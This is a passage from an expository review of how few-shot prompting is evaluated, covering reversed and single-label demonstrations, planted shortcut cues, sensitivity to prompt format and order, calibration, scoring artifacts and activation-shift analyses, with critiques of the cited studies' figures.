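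Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment and drew the opposite conclusion. They reversed the labels in both the demonstrations and the answer key, used 4 to 32 demonstrations, and measured the improvement over a prompt with no demonstrations. All seven models improved, so Wang and colleagues concluded that all of them can learn unfamiliar associations from a prompt.

A model that classifies 90% of reviews correctly without demonstrations scores only 10% against a reversed key. If reversed demonstrations merely made it guess at random, it would score 50%, gaining 40 points without learning a new rule.

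Krishna Kumar reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 90.4% on SST-2 without demonstrations, or 9.6% when scored against the reversed labels. With eight reversed demonstrations, its score against the reversed labels rose to 52.6%. By Wang and colleagues' measure, this 43-point gain is a clear success, but Krishna Kumar counts the same behaviour as a complete failure. Claiming that a model learned the reversal requires agreement with the reversed labels well above chance, not just a gain.

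The limit also depends on the number of demonstrations and the size of the model. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested OLMo 3, a family of models with public checkpoints (versions saved during pre-training). Their prompts with reversed labels contained 24 demonstrations for IMDB and 64 for SST-2. On IMDB, the small models consistently kept the usual meaning of the labels, whereas the large ones often followed the reversal.

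A model can also follow the reversed labels on one dataset but not on another. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints between reversed-label scores on SST-2 and IMDB, although both test sentiment in film reviews. They suggest that the longer IMDB reviews contain more words like "happy" and "sad", which make the model more likely to give the usual labels.

### The same label every time

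Liu gave six base models (models without instruction tuning) eight demonstrations that all had the same label. The models came from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families and had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, the model reads a short description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". After eight demonstrations labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 0% for four of the models and at most 12% for the other two.

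The 0% score looks worse than it is, because Liu scored only the animal that the demonstrations left out. A model that always answers "cat" gets 0% on dogs and 100% on cats, or 50% overall. Liu chose this measure to keep the easy cat items from masking the effect, and confirmed the same result with the two animals swapped. The 0% here means that the model repeats the demonstrated label, not that it has learned a reversed rule.

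The comparison condition is also weak for some models. With balanced labels, Llama 3.2 1B got 51% of the dog descriptions right, Qwen3.5 0.8B got 53% and Pythia 1B got 56%. These models changed from inconsistent answers to constant ones, but they did not lose a working classifier. The results for Qwen3 8B, whose accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, are much better evidence. So are the results from a version with four animals, in which three models scored 78% to 92% with balanced labels, well above the 25% expected from guessing, and 0% when all the demonstrations shared one wrong label.

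Repeating the label may not be a mistake, since eight demonstrations with a single label are good evidence that the task is to produce that label. Liu accepts that a model weighing the evidence for different tasks would conclude this. To rule it out as a full explanation, he labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of nonsense words ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"). Four models then gave these five words 42% to 67% of the probability for the next token, and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu takes this to show that models treat the demonstrated labels as the complete list of permitted answers.

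That description seems right, but it does not show that a model has abandoned a sensible reading of the prompt. A person who saw eight animals labelled with nonsense words would probably answer with a nonsense word too. The result fits well with Long and colleagues' finding that much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from showing which labels are allowed.

When Liu replaced the last of the eight demonstrations with a correctly labelled dog, accuracy on dogs rose from 0% to 100%. The same demonstration in first place made no difference. He attributes this to a strong preference for recent labels, and suggests that adding a correct, different example at the end of a prompt could be a simple defence. But every scored query was a dog, so a model that copied the most recent label would also get 100%, and it would answer "dog" to a description of a cat. Liu does not report results for a conflict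 item, such as a cat query, on which copying the label and classifying correctly would give different answers. One would want to score cat queries with the same prompt before relying on the defence.

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports a result from a much larger model that looks like the opposite of Liu's. The paper tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros. In one experiment, GPT-4o's prompts contained only demonstrations with negative labels, and its average accuracy was at least as high as with ordinary demonstrations.

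De Wynter's average scores do not rule out that bigger, instruction-tuned models also repeat a label. The test sets were balanced, so a model that always gives the negative answer scores about 50%. GPT-4o averaged 43% to 58% in the ordinary tests, depending on the style of prompt. (These averages include one arithmetic task that the negative-label experiment left out, which lowers them somewhat.) A model could score in this range by working out some of the answers or by repeating "no". Separate scores for positive and negative items would distinguish the two.

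### Cues planted in the demonstrations

Judging by the exclamation mark in the invented example is a shortcut, the term researchers use for a simple rule that works on ordinary test items but fails on harder ones. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments in which researchers deliberately put cues for shortcuts into the demonstrations. The cue can be a letter, sign, number or repeated sentence that appears only with one label, or it can be a topic or a style, such as Shakespearean English. For example, if all the demonstrations that mention cities are labelled negative and all those that mention countries are labelled positive, a model may label a cheerful sentence about a new city negative.

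Many of the studies in the survey found that planted cues lower performance when the test items no longer follow them. Song and colleagues distinguish these shortcuts, which a model acquires from the demonstrations, from "instinctive" ones it brings from its training, such as a preference for common words. A researcher can detect an acquired shortcut by removing the cue from the demonstrations and checking whether the preference disappears. A preference from training would remain, so detecting it requires a different test.

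Wen and colleagues built prompts in which the planted cue fits every demonstration. In one set, the prompt contains 32 simple arithmetic problems whose answers run in order from 1 to 32. Both "do the arithmetic" and "add one to the previous answer" fit every answer. The query might then be 68 − 62, for which arithmetic gives 6 and counting gives 33. They scored the model by whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the next number in the sequence.

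For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the score depended heavily on which pre-training checkpoint was tested. It was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. On ten ordinary datasets, including maths word problems, performance stayed stable throughout pre-training. So the drop to 0% probably came from a shift in the balance between two available rules, rather than from the model forgetting how to subtract. A standard benchmark would not have revealed this shift.

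Wen and colleagues could also steer a checkpoint towards counting or arithmetic. They selected stretches of pre-training data that had coincided with more of one behaviour or the other in the original run. Further training on each kind of data stabilised the corresponding behaviour, while training on randomly chosen data left the behaviour fluctuating. They describe this as a small preliminary experiment, and it covers only one type of prompt.

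Another of their tests asks the model to judge statements true or false. The demonstrations are all obvious, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, so "is it true?" and "does it sound true?" fit them equally well. The queries separate these rules with surprising facts, for example that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A low score is harder to interpret than in the counting test, because a model that judged only by truth would still get the Mercury item wrong if it had not learned the fact. A conflict item is useful only if the model could have answered it correctly under the intended rule, which for facts like this one means first checking that the model gets them right in a neutral prompt.

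Findings conflict on whether larger models are more prone to planted cues. Song and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were more susceptible, and suggest that this is because large models are better at learning new mappings from demonstrations, including unwanted ones. In Wen and colleagues' tests with repeated or ascending answers, the 32-billion-parameter model avoided the pattern more often than the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model stayed near 0% on a letter-counting task throughout pre-training.

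Both findings could be right if the result depends on which rule is harder for the model. Small models are often bad at counting letters but good at repeating an answer. In sentiment classification, the task is familiar from pre-training, and the model has to pick up the planted cue from the prompt. This is a conjecture, but it would be simple to test by putting the same cue into an easy task and a hard one.

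### Queries unlike the demonstrations

To write conflict items, researchers must first specify an alternative rule. A looser approach is to make the queries progressively less like the demonstrations, in the hope that any shortcut will eventually fail. De Wynter's study is the largest example, with 1.89 million predictions per model and up to 100 demonstrations in a prompt. It uses a strict definition from learning theory, under which a system has learned a task only if its error stays low whatever distribution the new inputs come from. The tasks mostly use strings of arbitrary symbols, to keep the models from relying on what they know about ordinary language.

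Average accuracy rose with more demonstrations, peaking at 50 to 100. It fell as the test inputs moved away from the distribution of the demonstrations. The decline was more than three times as steep for chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, as for prompts with demonstrations alone. De Wynter concludes that the models had learned, but in a fragile way, by picking up regularities of the particular examples in the prompt.

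A drop in accuracy is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish it. In some tasks, moving away from the demonstrations also changes the problem's difficulty, for instance by changing the size of a maze. A model that followed the right procedure but made occasional mistakes would also do worse on larger mazes. The simple classifiers that de Wynter trained for comparison also lost accuracy on the shifted inputs in all but one task. Testing on shifted inputs can show that something is wrong with a model's rule, but showing what the model is doing instead requires a specific conflict item.

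In the same study, De Wynter replaced the words of the task instruction with random words and kept the demonstrations. Accuracy started low, sometimes at zero, but with enough demonstrations it came close to the accuracy with real instructions. A high score on a prompt with a clear instruction and 100 demonstrations therefore doesn't show that the instruction contributed anything.

### Would enough tests settle the matter?

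One could object that all of this is an argument for better tests, not for looking inside models. Wen and colleagues hold that matching patterns and inferring the task are different computations, but that the difference can be detected from behaviour. Their counting prompts support this. If a model answers 6 when continuing the sequence would give 33, and does so on hundreds of varied items, it is not just continuing the sequence. As tests are added for label frequency, recent labels, word association and other cues, the remaining rival explanations will become increasingly far-fetched.

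That is a good reason to run behavioural tests first, and for many purposes they are enough. But a conflict item only excludes a rival rule that somebody thought of. In the invented example, 9 right answers out of 10 exclude a rule based on the exclamation mark, but not one based on the word "great", unless "great" also conflicts with sentiment in some of those reviews. It is easy to miss a rival rule, as Liu did with the cat queries.

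The results also may not carry over to other checkpoints or datasets. With OLMo 3, a conclusion about the counting prompts held for one checkpoint but no longer held after 20 billion more tokens of training. The weak correlation between SST-2 and IMDB means that even a single checkpoint can follow different rules on two datasets for the same task. A developer would have to test a model again after updating it or moving it to a new kind of text.

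Evidence from inside a model can suggest rival rules that nobody had considered, for example if a component turns out to respond to punctuation. It can also distinguish models that behave alike. Wang and colleagues found that their models had similar learning curves with reversed labels, but that function vectors contributed less to the behaviour of Mamba2, a state-space model, than to that of most others. This difference in mechanism doesn't necessarily mean that the models follow different rules.

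A model's activations can also be consistent with more than one rule. If exclamation marks and favourable reviews nearly always occur together, a direction in the hidden state that seems to represent sentiment may represent the exclamation mark. Distinguishing the rules in activations requires the same conflict items as distinguishing them in answers, such as unfavourable reviews with exclamation marks.

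### Does the rule matter if the answers are right?

A more practical objection is that users want correct answers and need not care how a model arrives at them. This is right for a fixed set of inputs. Someone who needs labels only for those 100 reviews gets equal value from both models.

In most uses, the share of conflict items can change after the test. Suppose the same two models are used on a site where angry customers write "Never again!" and satisfied ones write calm paragraphs. If the exclamation mark now disagrees with sentiment in 80 out of 100 reviews, the model that follows the mark scores 20, while the other should still score about 90. The site's owner could not have predicted this gap from the original scores.

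The change can also be deliberate. Some systems automatically choose demonstrations from a collection of stored examples. Liu points out that anyone who can add to that collection could fill the prompt with a single label and so decide the model's answer without access to the model. A model that relied on the content of the query would be harder to manipulate this way.

There is some evidence that the difference carries over to other abilities. Wen and colleagues took two checkpoints of OLMo 3, one that did well on their conflict tests and one that did badly, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the better checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the other scored 29.8%. After general training with some safety examples, the better checkpoint scored 53% on resistance to an attack that supplies the opening words of a harmful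 answer, and the other scored 21%. The better checkpoint had seen less text, 4.5 trillion tokens against 4.9 trillion, so more pre-training does not explain its advantage.

Two checkpoints of one model are a small sample, and they may differ in more than the rules they tend to follow. Wen and colleagues also tested nearby checkpoints, and the one at 4.5 trillion tokens still generalised best.

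## Auditing a prompt for effects of format, wording and scoring

A conflict item tests one rival rule at a time. A prompt audit is a broader check of how much a model's answers depend on the prompt. It runs the same queries through several versions of a prompt and compares the answers. The steps are:

1. Inspect the demonstrations for features that differ between labels.
2. Replace the query with an empty one, and see which label the model prefers.
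3. Vary the order, template and wording while the task and queries stay fixed, and report the range of scores.
4. If the aim is to compare models, run every model on every version.
5. Count wrong answers separately from answers that the scoring script could not read.

### Inspecting the demonstrations

Here is an invented prompt for classifying film reviews, without its query:

```
Review: A dull, lifeless sequel.                              Sentiment: negative
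Review: Great fun from start to finish, with a great cast.    Sentiment: positive
Review: Great songs, and the leads are a joy to watch.        Sentiment: positive
Review: A great family film that never talks down to anyone.  Sentiment: positive
```

All four labels are correct, but the demonstrations fit several rules besides sentiment:

| Check | Finding | Rule that a model could follow instead |
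|---|---|---|
| Label counts | 3 positive, 1 negative | give the most frequent label |
| Last label | positive | repeat the latest label |
| Length | 4 words if negative, 10 if positive | long reviews are positive |
| Word overlap | "great" in every positive review and no negative one | "great" means positive |

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 tends to predict labels that are frequent in the prompt or close to its end. After three positive demonstrations and a final negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90% of film reviews negative. The model also repeated answers in a fact-retrieval task with four demonstrations, where 50.2% of its answers matched a demonstrated one, when only 24.7% should have.

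Choosing different demonstrations can even out the counts, lengths and words. The last label is harder to balance because some label has to come last, but an auditor can run the prompt with the demonstrations in several orders so that each label comes last equally often.

Some of a model's preferences come from pre-training, so they can't be seen in the demonstrations. Given no demonstrations, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a dataset with 14 equally common topics. Zhao and colleagues found that it tended to predict topics more often when their names were more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67).

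### A query without content

Zhao and colleagues measured a model's preference for particular labels by putting "N/A" where the query should be. With no review to judge, a model with no preference would give each label half the probability. After one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. This figure reflects the whole prompt as well as the model's own bias, so it doesn't identify the cause of the preference. Repeating the check with the demonstrations reversed would show how much their order contributes.

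The check also provides a correction, which they call contextual calibration:

```
q = softmax(W p + b)     with  W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹  and  b = 0
```

Here p lists the model's probabilities for the labels, scaled to add up to 1, and p_cf lists the same probabilities for the content-free query. W is a matrix with 1/p_cf on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it divides each label's probability by the probability that the label got from "N/A". Softmax doesn't change which entry is largest, so the calibrated answer is simply the label with the largest result after the division. For an invented review that the model considers 58% positive, the calculation is:

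| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free query | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Review ÷ content-free | 0.94 | 1.10 |

Calibration changes the answer from "positive" to "negative". With two labels, the correction is equivalent to moving the threshold, here from 50% to 61.8% for "positive".

Calibration helped weak classifiers a great deal. With four demonstrations on SST-2, a film-review dataset, it raised the average accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest version's accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%.

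No text is completely free of content. In a test with one demonstration, calibrating with the word "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, while calibrating with "the man." raised it to 79.4%. Zhao and colleagues therefore average over several inputs. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a worse problem in tasks that compare two texts. If "N/A" fills both the question and the answer, the two texts are identical, and a model may reasonably predict that one implies the other. The check would measure a bias towards "entailment" that its own input created.

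Moving the threshold also can't fix a bad rule. A model that ranks reviews by their exclamation marks will rank them the same way after calibration.

### Changing the order and the format

Early work on few-shot prompting found that accuracy can depend heavily on the order of the demonstrations. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3 got 88.5% of reviews right with two demonstrations, and 51.3% after they swapped the two. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. In sentiment classification, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance.

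Most of the failing prompts led the model to give one label far too often, which is consistent with the results on recent labels. Calibration raised accuracy, as expected, but scores still varied widely between example orders. So either example order does more than shift the threshold, or a content-free query doesn't estimate the shift well enough.

Larger models' accuracy varied less on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 93.9% on SST-2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but it averaged 71.2% on classifying sentences as subjective or objective, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Lu and colleagues used only two sets of demonstrations and 12 orders for this model because of the cost.

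Formatting can matter as much as order. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering of a prompt. They used 53 tasks and several models, including Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, and kept the demonstrations and their order fixed. For each task they calculated the spread:

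```
spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format
```

With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points and the largest was 76. The spread persisted with larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning. In one task, sorting passages by type of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. With four possible answers, 4.3% is far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the model was probably giving a rare label almost every time.

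Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores instead of a single score. The range should come with the number of formats tried, because adding formats can only widen it. They estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread for about 17% of tasks. A median is also useful, since one bad format can produce a large spread by itself. So is a count of how many individual answers changed.

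### Separating the model from the template

If an audit covers several models, the scores form a table, and variance partitioning can show where the differences come from. Suppose that two models answer the same queries under three templates, with these invented accuracies:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84 | 72 | 60 | 72 |
| Model B | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
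| Mean | 76 | 70 | 64 | 70 |

Each score is a sum of four parts:

```
score = overall mean + model effect + template effect + interaction
```

Model A averages 2 points above the overall mean of 70, and template 1 averages 6 points above it. Adding those two effects to the mean gives a predicted score of 78 for model A with template 1. The actual score is 84, so the interaction is +6. Across the three templates, the interaction is +6, 0 and −6 for model A, and −6, 0 and +6 for model B.

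We can compare the effects by squaring each one in all six cells and adding up the squares. This gives 24 for the model, 144 for the template and 144 for the interaction, or about 8%, 46% and 46% of the total of 312.

The template effect changes the scores but does little to distort a comparison between models. If the interaction were zero, model A would score 78, 72 and 66, and model B would score 74, 68 and 62. Model A would lead by 4 points with every template, so any one template would be enough to rank the models correctly.

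The interaction is more serious because it can change which model comes first. In the table, model A leads by 16 points with template 1 and by 4 with template 2, but trails by 8 with template 3. A researcher who used only template 3 would recommend the wrong model for anyone using template 1. Not every interaction reverses a ranking, since if model B scored 16 points lower with every template, model A would lead by 32, 20 and 8 points.

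When each cell has only one score, the measured interaction also reflects chance in the choice of queries. Running the same queries again doesn't help if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. An auditor needs new queries or new demonstrations to test whether the pattern recurs.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on the prompt format. Sclar and colleagues compared Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one model led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% probability that the other led by at least 2 points in another format. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals. The ranking of formats also varied between models. A format that beat another on one model did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time.

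An order of demonstrations that works well on one model may not work well on another. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 possible orders of four demonstrations by accuracy on two GPT-3 models, with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.05. *Order Matters* (2025) also reports that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find. Comparing two models with a prompt tuned on one of them therefore favours that model.

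### Personality questionnaires

Measuring how much a template changes the results is more useful when the change can be compared with an intended effect. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for personality tests in *The Unsampled Truth*. In these tests, researchers give a model a persona, a short description of someone to play, and ask it to rate statements such as "Is talkative" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The intended effect is the persona's, which should determine the ratings.

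They used five personas and wrote or collected five versions of each of four other components, which were meant to be equivalent:

- the wording of the persona;
- the task instruction;
- the wording of the statement;
- the symbols for the five answers, such as 1–5, A–E or I–V.

They call the set of all combinations of these four components the Prompt Variant Matrix. It has 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each pairing of persona and statement, so the five personas give 3,125 prompts per statement. The statements came from the Big Five Inventory, which covers broad traits such as extraversion, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They tested 13 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families.

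The study used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the probabilities of the five answers moved between prompts. Moving all the probability from one answer to the next is a distance of 1, and moving half of it is 0.5. On the Big Five, two supposedly equivalent prompts for the same persona differed on average by 0.50 to 1.05, depending on the model. The average for Qwen3 14B was 0.58, so a change that should have made no difference moved its rating by more than half a step on average.

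They then partitioned the variation and calculated what share of it came from artifacts:

```
artifact share = A / (A + P)
```

P is the share of all variation that the choice of persona explains, and A is the total share explained by the other four components. If the persona explained 20% and the others 12%, 10%, 4% and 4%, the artifact share would be 30/50, or 60%. The remaining half of the variation would come from interactions, which the formula leaves out.

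Even among the 14-billion-parameter models, some Big Five statements had an artifact share above 50%. For most models, the median Dark Triad statement had an artifact share between 80% and 100%. In nearly every model, changes to the instructions and answer symbols shifted the ratings more than paraphrases of the persona or the statement did.

An artifact share above 50% is less striking than it sounds, because the formula compares the sum of four artifact components with a single persona component. If all five had equal effects, the artifact share would be 80%. The share also depends on which personas the researchers picked. One persona is a 28-year-old who likes photography, yoga and late-night coding, which gives a model little information for rating statements about manipulating people. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may lack enough detail for some traits.

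The versions are also probably not all equivalent. Only one of the five instructions tells the model to respond in a way that matches its description, so a model that stays closer to its persona under that version is following the instruction. This matters because instructions were among the largest sources of variation. One paraphrase of the coder's persona changes procrastination over financial reviews into financial struggles and "the heavy weight of economic pressure", but this matters less because persona paraphrases usually had small effects.

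The answer symbols are the clearest evidence of an artifact. Whether "agree" has the label 4 or D has no bearing on anyone's personality.

### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each, and compared two kinds of scoring. Conventional scoring uses the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, or searches its text for an answer in a fixed form. The alternative uses another language model as a judge, which sees the question, the correct answer and the full response, and decides whether the response is right.

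On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template when they used option probabilities. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points. With the judge, it was 0.5 points. Model rankings also became more consistent from one template to another. These are the average rank correlations for the same four open models:

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Judge |
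|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Adding three proprietary models to the comparison raises the correlations with the judge to about 0.9 or more, partly because the larger set is easier to rank. On ARC-Challenge, the proprietary models scored 94% to 96% and the open ones 83% to 90%, so the proprietary models would rank above the open ones under almost any template.

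A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional script could recognise equivalent expressions and gave almost the same rank correlation as the judge (0.96 for both).

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the responses to 50 questions per benchmark, and their marks mostly agreed with the judge's. For 73% of questions, the response was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. They take this as evidence that templates make little difference, but correctness changed with the template on the other 27% of questions, and on 48% of the difficult GPQA Diamond questions. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was nearly constant across templates, yet the correctness of its answers changed on 7 of the 50 sampled questions. A stable average is enough for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that the template has no effect on individual answers.

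Scoring can change which format looks better. When Sclar and colleagues removed the colons in the stereotype task, accuracy rose by 78 points if they took the most probable valid label as the model's answer. If they instead checked whether the model's text began with the right label, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 33.2%. Across all their tasks, this text matching gave median spreads of 12 to 28 points. One reason is that models sometimes produced no valid label. For the Falcon models, accuracy was strongly correlated with the share of valid answers (0.93 to 0.96).

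An audit should sort answers into right, wrong and unreadable. If 60 answers out of 100 are right, 12 are wrong and 28 are unreadable, accuracy is 60% overall but 83% among the readable answers. Neither figure is enough alone. The unreadable answers may come from the hardest queries, which would make 83% too high. An unreadable answer is a failure for software that needs a label, but it is missing data for a claim about which rule the model follows.

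Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, show how much can depend on the script. They asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight demonstrations. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines how many articles of a topic the model finds with how often it is right when it names that topic, averaged over topics. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

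| Demonstrations | Unreadable, first script | F1, first script | Unreadable, corrected script | F1, corrected script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.37 | 0% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.26 | 2% | 0.79 |

At five demonstrations, switching scoring scripts changed the score by 0.53, more than any change in the number of demonstrations did with the corrected script. Dwivedi and Soni blame the model's wordy answers, and give an example sentence that ends with the label "World". This explanation doesn't fit their published code. The first script searches for a label anywhere in the answer, so it would have found that one. Dwivedi and Soni also limited answers to 20 tokens, which would have cut the sentence off before the label. The table shows that the two scripts disagreed, but the reason remains unclear.

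The corrected scores still fall from 0.91 without demonstrations to 0.64 with two, and every answer is readable in both cases, so the model was giving wrong labels. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few demonstrations disrupt a strong model's existing way of classifying. A simpler possibility is that two demonstrations can show at most two of the four topics, and models tend to stick to the labels they have seen, as in Liu's experiments with nonsense words. Dwivedi and Soni also arranged the demonstrations by topic, so the last label could have affected the answers. Counting the model's answers by topic would help test the last two explanations.

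The questionnaire results are harder to attribute to scoring. Schwager and colleagues also read option probabilities, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise. In most of the models Schwager and colleagues tested, 10% to 15% of the probability went to tokens that were not valid answers, and in the two larger Ministral models the figure was over 30%. But it was 0.1% in Qwen3 8B, whose ratings still moved by an average of 0.63 steps between equivalent prompts. Qwen3 8B would almost always write one of the five answer symbols, so a better scoring script would recover little. The experiment does not show whether the model would express the same opinion in free text.

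The two studies also measure different things. Hua and colleagues tested questions with correct answers, mostly on models that could answer many of them. Their templates varied the instruction and answer format, but not the order of demonstrations. A question such as whether a persona is talkative has no correct answer, and changes to the prompt more easily shift a model's answer when its preference is weak. Schwager and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters and had no human comparison group, although people's survey answers also shift with wording and order. Scoring probably inflated many of the older accuracy spreads, and prompts probably still have a real effect where the task leaves the answer open. Neither study justifies applying its result to a new combination of model and task without checking.

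### What a stable score leaves open

An audit measures how much the answers depend on the features the auditor varied. A model that labels a review positive whenever it contains an exclamation mark would give the same answers under every template and order of demonstrations, so its spread would be zero. It would pass every step after the inspection of the demonstrations. Varying the template can't expose this rule because the exclamation mark is in the query.

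A low spread can also mean that a model ignores part of its prompt. Schwager and colleagues found that some prompt changes hardly affected Llama 3.2 1B. They attribute this to the model failing to process those parts of the prompt, since the persona had almost no effect on the model's ratings either. An audit should therefore include at least one change that ought to affect the output, such as a different persona or a switch from antonyms to synonyms.

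A high spread across templates is just as ambiguous about which rule the model follows. The model may classify by sentiment under every template but lean towards "positive" under some of them. Calibration could then recover most of its accuracy. Or it may classify by sentiment under one template and by length under another. Both would produce the same kind of drop in the audit. To distinguish them, a researcher has to run conflict items, such as short favourable reviews and long unfavourable ones, under each template.

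## What differences in activations and probes can show

Conflict items and prompt audits use only a model's answers, but researchers can also record its activations on the same prompts. They can measure how far an activation moves when the prompt changes, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as the task from the activation. Both methods pick up length, layout and vocabulary as readily as they pick up the task, so a result means little without a comparison that controls for these surface features.

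### Separating content from length

Ovcharov used representation shift to test one explanation for why demonstrations sometimes make a model worse. Under what he calls the distortion hypothesis, demonstrations push the hidden state away from the right answer, so a larger shift should do more harm. In his main test, 12 open-weight models sorted 204 Ukrainian news texts into seven topics, with and without demonstrations.

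The few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the others, and length alone may move a hidden state. To estimate that effect, he replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length and recorded the hidden state again. This gives three quantities:

```
few-shot shift    = 1 − cos(h_zero-shot, h_few-shot)
random-text shift = 1 − cos(h_zero-shot, h_random)
content delta     = few-shot shift − random-text shift
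```

For Llama 3.3 70B, the content delta is 0.319 − 0.252 = 0.067, so random text reproduced 79% of the shift. For Granite 3.1 8B it is 0.610 − 0.087 = 0.523, and random text reproduced only 14%. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Few-shot shift | Random-text shift | Content delta | Accuracy gained from demonstrations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | 23.5 |
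| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | −2.5 |

(Two of the differences are off by 0.001, probably because of rounding.)

The abstract attributes 40% to 79% of the shift to length, but only three of the 12 models fall in that range. For the other nine, random text reproduced a third of the shift or less, and the median for all 12 is about 22%. Length is therefore a less serious confound in most of the models than the abstract suggests.

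### Does the content delta predict the benefit?

Ovcharov reports that the accuracy gained from demonstrations has a correlation of 0.20 with the raw shift and 0.65 (p = 0.043) with the content delta. Both figures come from ten models, because the other two did not give valid answers. He concludes that the control reverses the result, and that models benefit more when the content of the demonstrations changes their hidden states more.

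These two figures are not comparable. The 0.65 is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, while the 0.20 appears to be a Pearson correlation, which measures how well the points fit a straight line. Recalculating both kinds from his published table gives:

| | Raw shift | Content delta |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Spearman | 0.41 | 0.65 |

Neither method reproduces the 0.20 for the news task. The raw correlation between rankings was already positive, and the control strengthened it. Still, the distortion hypothesis predicts negative correlations, and none of the four is negative, so the results support that part of his conclusion. The sample is very small, though. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% interval from just above 0 to about 0.9.

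The robustness check also conflicts with the table. Ovcharov says the correlation weakens to 0.50 without Granite. On the published numbers it rises to 0.86, because Granite has by far the largest content delta but only a middling gain. Removing Llama 3.3 70B lowers the correlation to 0.51, so he may have named the wrong model.

He also says that the two models that got worse with demonstrations, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 14B, have the lowest content deltas among the transformers with valid answers. This is true of Llama, but Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 32B have lower deltas than Qwen3 14B. The evidence that Qwen3 14B got worse is also weak. The model gained 35 points on news, the task on which he measured the shift. On a second task, predicting the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases, it lost half a point, or one case out of 196.

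A model's accuracy without demonstrations is a simpler measure and predicts the gain at least as well. Across the ten models, lower accuracy goes with a larger gain (Spearman correlation of about 0.75 in magnitude), partly because a low starting score leaves more room to improve. But lower accuracy also goes with a larger content delta (about 0.83), so the content delta may largely reflect poor accuracy without demonstrations.

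Mistral 7B, for instance, got 6.9% right without demonstrations, while random guessing among the seven topics would give about 14%. It was probably giving many answers that were not on the list of topics, so much of its gain from demonstrations, and of the change in its hidden state, may come from restricting its answers to that list, an effect Long and colleagues call label space.

### What the random-text control leaves in

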